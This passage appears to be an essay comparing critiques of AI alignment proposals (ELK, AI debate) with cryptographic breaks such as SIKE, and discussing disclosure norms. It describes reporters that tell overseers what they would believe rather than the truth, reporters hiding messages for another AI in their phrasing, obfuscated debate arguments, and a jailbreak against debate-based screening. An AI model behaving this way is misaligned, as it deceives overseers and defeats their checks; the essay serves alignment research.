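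A thief might raise a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond still in place. Suppose the first attempt takes one second and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second and the camera misses it. A direct translator's answer barely changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator's changes from "gone" to "safe", so the penalty should expose the simulator.

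The Center's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes the text but can reverse its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump after a tiny change in the predictor's internal state, and the penalty could favor the human simulator. A builder might require the predictor to describe the world more smoothly, but an honest account of the world can still contain jumps, because a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later.

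The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to other popular strategies:

| Proposed strategy | The Center's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | The reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and invents a story that fits the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI model | The reporter hides information for that model in its phrasing, or in answers that people can't check |
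| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter can use | Working out what a person would believe may take less information than working out the truth |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may start using a completely new way of modeling the world, and a human simulator may be easier to add for it than an honest translator |

The Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 maximum. A prize meant that the Center needed a new counterexample to defeat a strategy, not that the strategy worked. The Center said most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and admitted to many fuzzy judgment calls and slightly inconsistent standards. Unlike Craig Costello's SIKE challenge, which paid people to break a design,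 the ELK contest paid people to propose designs, and the Center did most of the breaking itself.

### What counts as a break

Castryck and Decru's program recovered SIKE keys that anyone could check, whereas the Center's counterexamples describe predictors that may never exist. Readers can check that a counterexample is consistent, but not whether a real model would behave that way. Christiano and colleagues reply that a good strategy shouldn't fail in a simple case, since real models will probably be harder. This is reasonable if the goal is a method that works in every possible case. But a developer who needs something that usually works on next year's model could accept the counterexample and still use the strategy.

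Cryptographers can estimate how much work an attack on a cipher or signature scheme would take even when nobody can run it, as they did for HAWK-512. A counterexample to an ELK strategy comes with no comparable estimate, so readers can't tell from one whether the weakness is urgent or remote.

Barnes and Christiano had somewhat better evidence, because people had used obfuscated arguments in real debates. But they could say only that they saw no way to tell such arguments from honest ones, and someone else might find a way. The theorem by Li and colleagues is easier to check but, like the security proof for SSH, applies only where its assumptions hold.

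Critics of alignment proposals also have no fixed version to criticize. NIST's candidates come with specifications and named parameter sets, so a critic can say exactly which version of HAWK an attack affects. The rules of debate have changed from paper to paper, and an objection to the 2018 rules may not apply to those of 2026. The newer papers include parameters, such as how sensitive an argument may be, but don't set their values for any particular model. The ELK contest came closer to a standard format, since every entrant had to specify a training strategy and deal with the same list of counterexamples. Even so, in June 2026 Friedl (2026) and four co-authors were still working on a formally precise definition of the ELK problem.

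HAWK's designers could formally withdraw it, but alignment researchers have no agreed way to withdraw a proposal. Researchers did not abandon debate after the criticism of 2020, and that was probably right, because later work turned a vague objection into a precise limit, and a developer might combine a partly successful method with others. But a developer who reads only the 2018 paper could easily miss the problem, since no official list gives the proposal's current status.

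### Finding out who uses a proposal

The early adopters of SIDH and Rainbow said publicly what they used, but a company that trains a model with debate may leave no sign of it in the product. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the model can answer a question without holding a debate. A user who sees only the answer can't tell how the company trained the model.

Companies have taken an interest in debate. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes debate between AI models with a human moderator as his group's main line of work, and credits a collaborator at Anthropic with helping to develop the plan. The talk is evidence that debate is being researched, but not that any deployed model was trained with it. Li and colleagues do report that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has relied on a "debate-like"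 method. In that method, published by Shao and co-authors in 2025, one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

It isn't clear whether this makes debate a deployed method. The training uses the general idea but not the exact rules that Barnes and Christiano tested, and a wrong proof is usually less dangerous than bad advice about a weapon. A critic who wanted to warn every company using something similar would first have to learn about training methods that companies may keep secret, so most critics can reach them all only by publishing.

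### Reasons to keep criticism private

The Alignment Research Center briefly kept some criticism private. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* named the first winners but said that summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples would follow after the deadline of 15 February. The delay kept later entrants from copying the winners but meant they could repeat mistakes the Center had already identified.

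In the comments under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one reader asked whether the proposals were available anywhere or meant to stay private. An earlier prizewinner looked forward to their publication so that people could "build on each others’ ideas in the open". The prizewinner estimated that, without an earlier public comment by Scott Viteri, they would have been only half as likely to think of their own idea, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize.

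Secrecy would be easier to defend if a criticism contained details that help somebody cause harm. Barnes and Christiano published a general method for building obfuscated arguments, and the Center described how a reporter could pass hidden messages to another AI model. Companies train models on text from the internet, so a future model could learn these tricks from the papers that warn about them. A critic worried about this might send the details only to companies working on debate.

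But a model may not need to read about obfuscation to use it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged naturally in the earlier experiments, and think training could lead to it in some settings. If winning debates earns a reward, a capable model may discover the trick by trial and error. Secrecy would then mainly keep the criticism from the researchers who need to design better rules. ELK's worst-case method leads to the same conclusion, because under it a strategy that works only while the model doesn't know a certain trick counts as a failure.

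The case for keeping an attack private is stronger when a critic has a working method against a particular model. Suppose a company uses debating models to screen requests to a chatbot, and somebody finds a text that reliably makes the screening fail. That text is a jailbreak, and the finder should report it as one. The general weakness in debate can still be public, since describing it doesn't reveal what to type.

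Critics can also show a draft to the people behind a proposal, as Barnes and Christiano did with Irving. The designers can point out a misunderstanding or an existing answer, even though they have no patch to send to users. This matters more than it did for SIKE, because no one can check the criticism by running a program. A few weeks should be enough for the review, and the critic doesn't have to wait until the designers find a solution. With obfuscated arguments, that would have meant waiting five years for a partial solution.
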